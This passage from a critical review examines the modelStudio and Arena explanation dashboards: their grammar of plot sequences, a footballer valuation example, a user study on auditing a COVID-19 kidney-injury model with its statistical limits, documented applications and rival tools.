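LIME, which modelStudio doesn't include, approximates the model around one case with a simpler model. SHAP methods are based on Shapley values.

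The grammar then sets out which plot can follow which. It is a context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules of the kind linguists use to describe sentences, except that its "words" are plots. Baniecki and colleagues give this rule for what can come after a ceteris paribus profile:

```
instance_profile_ → data_distribution · instance_profile_
                  | model_profile · model_profile_ · instance_profile_
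                  | ε
```

The vertical bar means "or", and ε means that the user stops. So the user can look at a histogram or a global curve such as partial dependence, or stop. Because `instance_profile_` appears again on the right-hand side, the user can look at several plots in turn. Similar rules let the user go from an attribution plot to a ceteris paribus profile or to permutation importance, and from a global curve to the raw data.

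The grammar's rules only lead from the case to the model to the data. Under these rules, an auditor who begins with permutation importance and notices a suspicious variable can't go on to an individual patient without starting a new sequence. modelStudio doesn't enforce this, since the reader can put any plot in any panel, so the grammar is better understood as a rationale for the design than as a description of what the software permits. Baniecki and colleagues didn't test whether their order works better than another.

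### Six questions about Cristiano Ronaldo

Baniecki and colleagues illustrate the grammar with their model of footballers' market values, which predicts 38 million euros for Cristiano Ronaldo. All the plots are available in modelStudio.

| Question | Plot | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What influences the estimate most? | Shapley values or break-down | Reactions and ball control raise it most; only age lowers it |
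| What if he were younger or older? | Ceteris paribus | The highest estimate is more than three times the lowest |
| How many players are his age? | Histogram | The vast majority are younger |
| Is the effect of age typical? | Partial dependence | Yes, value generally falls with age |
| How do age and value relate in the data? | Average value by age | A curve to compare with the model's |
| Which variables matter most overall? | Permutation importance | Reactions, age and ball control |

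The histogram is the most useful step because it shows that the training data included few players of Ronaldo's age, so the model's predictions for them may be poor. Someone who had seen only the ceteris paribus profile might accept the threefold difference without question.

But none of the six questions covers how close the estimate of 38 million is to the value recorded for Ronaldo in the data. The grammar has no symbol for a model's performance, so a user could follow it faithfully and end up with a detailed account of a bad estimate. modelStudio's residual plots can fill this gap.

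### How the user study worked

The participants played the role of a developer auditing a model before a hospital starts using it. The model, a random forest of 100 small trees, predicts with about 90% accuracy which COVID-19 patients will develop acute kidney injury. The data came from 390 patients at a Polish hospital, 18% of whom had the injury. The model uses two blood measurements, creatinine and myoglobin, and ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient has diabetes or a fever.

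For each of 12 patients, the participants decided three times whether the model's prediction was correct:

1. They first saw a break-down plot.
2. They then also saw a ceteris paribus profile of the variable with the largest share.
3. Finally, they also saw Shapley values and a ceteris paribus profile of another variable.

Participants could answer "definitely yes", "rather yes", "rather no", "definitely no" or "I don't know". The model was wrong about six of the 12 patients. Participants had access to permutation importance and two partial dependence plots throughout, so even at the first step they had some information about the model as a whole.

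In the table below, accuracy is the share of correct answers, whether "definitely" or "rather". Confidence is the share of "definitely" answers, right or wrong. The p-values compare one plot with four, first by a t-test and then by a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which makes weaker assumptions about the data.

| | One plot | Two plots | Four plots | p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.2% | 63.6% | 65.8% | 0.002; 0.004 |
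| Confidence | 23.1% | 29.4% | 35.3% | 0.004; 0.018 |
| "I don't know" | 12.8% | Not reported | 5.2% | 0.007; 0.007 |

Accuracy rose partly because fewer participants answered "I don't know", which did not count as correct. Those answers fell by about 7.5 percentage points, while wrong answers fell by less, from 35% to 29%. Among participants who gave an opinion, accuracy rose from about 60% to 69%.

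The tests treat the 12 patients, rather than the 30 participants, as the sample. They make it unlikely that the result is due to which patients happened to appear, but they provide less evidence about whether another 30 people would behave the same way.

### More plots, more confidence

The second plot brought 11.4 of the 13.6 points of improvement, and the last two added only 2.2. A t-test on Baniecki and colleagues' per-patient figures gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the step from one plot to two, and about 0.5 for the step from two to four. The study therefore provides no real evidence that four plots are better than two.

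Participants' confidence rose almost as much with the last two plots as with the second (p is about 0.04 for the last step), although their answers hardly improved with the last two. When asked what had influenced them, they most often named the new plots on the last screen (35.3% of cases), followed by the first ceteris paribus profile (27.5%), a comparison of local and global explanations (19.2%), and the break-down plot (16.7%).

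The averages also hide large differences between patients.

| Patient | Accuracy with one plot | Two plots | Four plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| 6 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| 8 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| 11 | 66.7% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| 12 | 10.0% | 53.3% | 33.3% |

Accuracy fell at the second plot for patient 10, and at the last step for patients 5, 11 and 12. In the method's favour, accuracy never finished below its starting level for any of the 12 patients. Patient 8 is the most worrying case. After two plots, only two of the 30 participants were right, but 13 answered "definitely", so at least 11 were certain and wrong, compared with at least four after one plot.

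### What the study can't separate

Everyone saw the plots in the same order, and no comparison group looked at the first plot again instead of seeing new ones. Baniecki and colleagues call the first answers a "control group", but the same people gave those answers earlier. Some participants might have improved just by thinking about the patient for longer. Baniecki and colleagues reply that time is a built-in part of a sequential analysis. That is reasonable if the question is whether a longer session helps, but it doesn't show whether the extra plots help.

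The design also can't separate the effect of combining plots from the effect of one good plot. Perhaps a ceteris paribus profile is more informative than a break-down plot for this task and would have worked as well alone. A study could test this by randomly assigning people to see one plot, the other, or both, and a fourth group to see the first plot twice.

The choice of patients may have favoured the full set of plots. Three experts in explainable machine learning judged 24 patients with access to all the explanations, and Baniecki and colleagues kept the 12 on which the experts agreed most. This kept the researchers' own preferences out of the selection, but it also selected patients whose full set of plots was relatively easy to interpret.

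The participants also did not represent the full range of intended users. Of the 46 people who began the questionnaire, 31 finished, and Baniecki and colleagues excluded one who had answered "I don't know" every time. Seventeen of the 31 were third-year undergraduates, only four had no experience of explainable machine learning, and nine had never worked on a medical application.

In a real audit, errors would also be much rarer. Suppose a reviewer rejected 66% of incorrect predictions and 34% of correct ones. If the model was wrong about ten patients in 100, the reviewer would catch six or seven of the errors but also reject about 30 of the 90 correct predictions. Those rejections could still help in choosing cases to re-examine, but they would be a poor basis for overruling the model.

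Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They used one task and a few combinations of plots, and they chose a fixed questionnaire over a live dashboard because it made answers easier to measure. They would like to repeat the study with physicians and let people explore freely. They also became more cautious about their findings. In the 2022 preprint, they concluded that sequential analysis "increases" people's performance and confidence, but in the 2023 journal version they changed this to "may increase".

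### Information overload

After the main task, 21 participants described possible problems with showing more explanations. Fifteen worried about mental effort, seven thought that extra plots could distract from the most important factors, and six said that the plots needed clear instructions. Four feared that more explanations could make them less certain about the model. Of the 19 who described benefits, 18 mentioned having more information, but only two mentioned a lower risk of mistakes.

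Baniecki and colleagues accept that a dashboard has to limit how much information it shows. modelStudio's four panels do this to some extent, but the reader still has to choose which plots and variables to look at. The questionnaire came with those choices already made, so the study may understate the overload that a real dashboard causes.

### Documented uses

The best-documented applications come from the group itself. In *Responsible Prediction Making of COVID-19 Mortality (Student Abstract)*, Baniecki and Biecek (2021) argue that most predictive models for COVID-19 neglected principles such as fairness and accountability. They made a modelStudio page for a mortality model to demonstrate an outside audit. Baniecki and colleagues later suggested that such a page could replace the simple decision tree other researchers had proposed for hospitals, but they don't report that any hospital adopted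 the page.

In *Explanation is a process*, Biecek (2023) uses COVID-19 mortality to teach IEMA with Arena. The tutorial compares a risk table from US public health statistics, a decision tree and two random forests. Biecek trains the tree and the forests on patients from spring 2020 and tests all four models on patients from that summer, which makes the comparison fairer than in the Titanic example. The curves show that the single tree is too shallow to capture the rising risk among the oldest patients. Biecek also reports that tens of thousands of people used a public web page with the COVID model and its explanations within two months, but this doesn't show how well they understood the plots.

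The tutorial states as a general rule that several complementary explanations work better than one. The user study supports this only for two plots in one task.

*Feature Importance of Stabilised Rammed Earth Components Affecting the Compressive Strength* (Anysz, Brzozowski and colleagues, 2020) is about an application outside machine learning: rammed earth, a building material made by compacting damp soil, here with added cement. The researchers crushed 434 samples and trained models to predict their strength from their ingredients. They used DALEX and modelStudio to calculate and plot permutation importance. Cement and water mattered most to the predictions, followed by silt and clay, then sand, then gravel.

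Their work shows both the value and the hazards of these methods. Silt and clay had a correlation of 0.95, and removing silt from the data changed the apparent importance of clay, so the researchers combined the two. They point out that shuffling one ingredient produces impossible mixtures whose parts don't add up to 100%. They checked the results against a second measure of importance, accumulated local effects and engineering practice. A dashboard can't do all these checks on its own. The study isn't fully independent of the software's makers, because all four researchers worked at Warsaw University of Technology and one, Wojciech Kretowicz, is also an author of dalex.

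Ecosyste.ms, an index that links scientific papers to software, lists only this paper as mentioning modelStudio. The index surely misses some uses, but there appears to be no independent evaluation of modelStudio or Arena from 2025 or 2026.

Clinical researchers use the underlying methods in their own tools. *Personalized Risk Analysis to Improve the Psychological Resilience of Women* (2023) describes a decision tool for breast cancer care that uses dalex's break-down plots and ceteris paribus profiles for individual patients. *Multicenter development of an interpretable machine learning model for prognosis* (2026), on patients with acute pancreatitis and kidney injury, presents a custom Shiny application with SHAP explanations for clinical staff without technical training. MI².AI hoped to reach such users, but the researchers built them a tool for one task, narrower than MI².AI's dashboards.

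Two other studies offer better examples of how to test the dashboards, because both gave people a working interface, which the IEMA study did not. *EXMOS* (2024) compares three versions of an explanation dashboard, one about the data, one about the model and one that combines both. *TalkToModel* (2022) compares a chat interface with a point-and-click dashboard that, like modelStudio, opens with variable importance.

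### Rival dashboards

In the 2022 preprint, Baniecki and colleagues compare eight tools on six features: local explanations, global explanations, plots of the data, interactivity, automation and customisation. Only modelStudio, Arena and Google's What-If Tool have all six. The comparison is useful as a list of features, but Baniecki and colleagues, who developed modelStudio, chose the features and decided which tools had them. They also say that the What-If Tool's sophisticated interface is a barrier for non-technical users, but they cite no test of that interface or modelStudio's.

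| Tool | Missing feature in the 2022 comparison | Release in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| modelStudio | None | None |
| Arena | None | dalex 1.8.0, January |
| What-If Tool | None | None known |
| InterpretML | Automation | 0.7.7, 14 March |
| shapash | Customisation | 2.8.0, 20 January |
| explainerdashboard | Not included | 0.5.2, 25 January |

The rival Python packages have kept developing since then. MAIF, the French insurer that develops shapash, added a plot that combines global and local importance, and a map that groups cases with similar explanations. explainerdashboard (2026) restored compatibility with recent versions of XGBoost and of the libraries that draw the dashboard's pages. InterpretML (2026) added support for Python 3.14.

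InterpretML also avoids some of the problem with its explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each variable so that a reader can inspect the model directly. Jenkins (2026) writes in *Package {interpret}*, the manual for the R version, that such models are as accurate as random forests and gradient-boosted trees. If that holds for a particular dataset, a developer may not need a black box.
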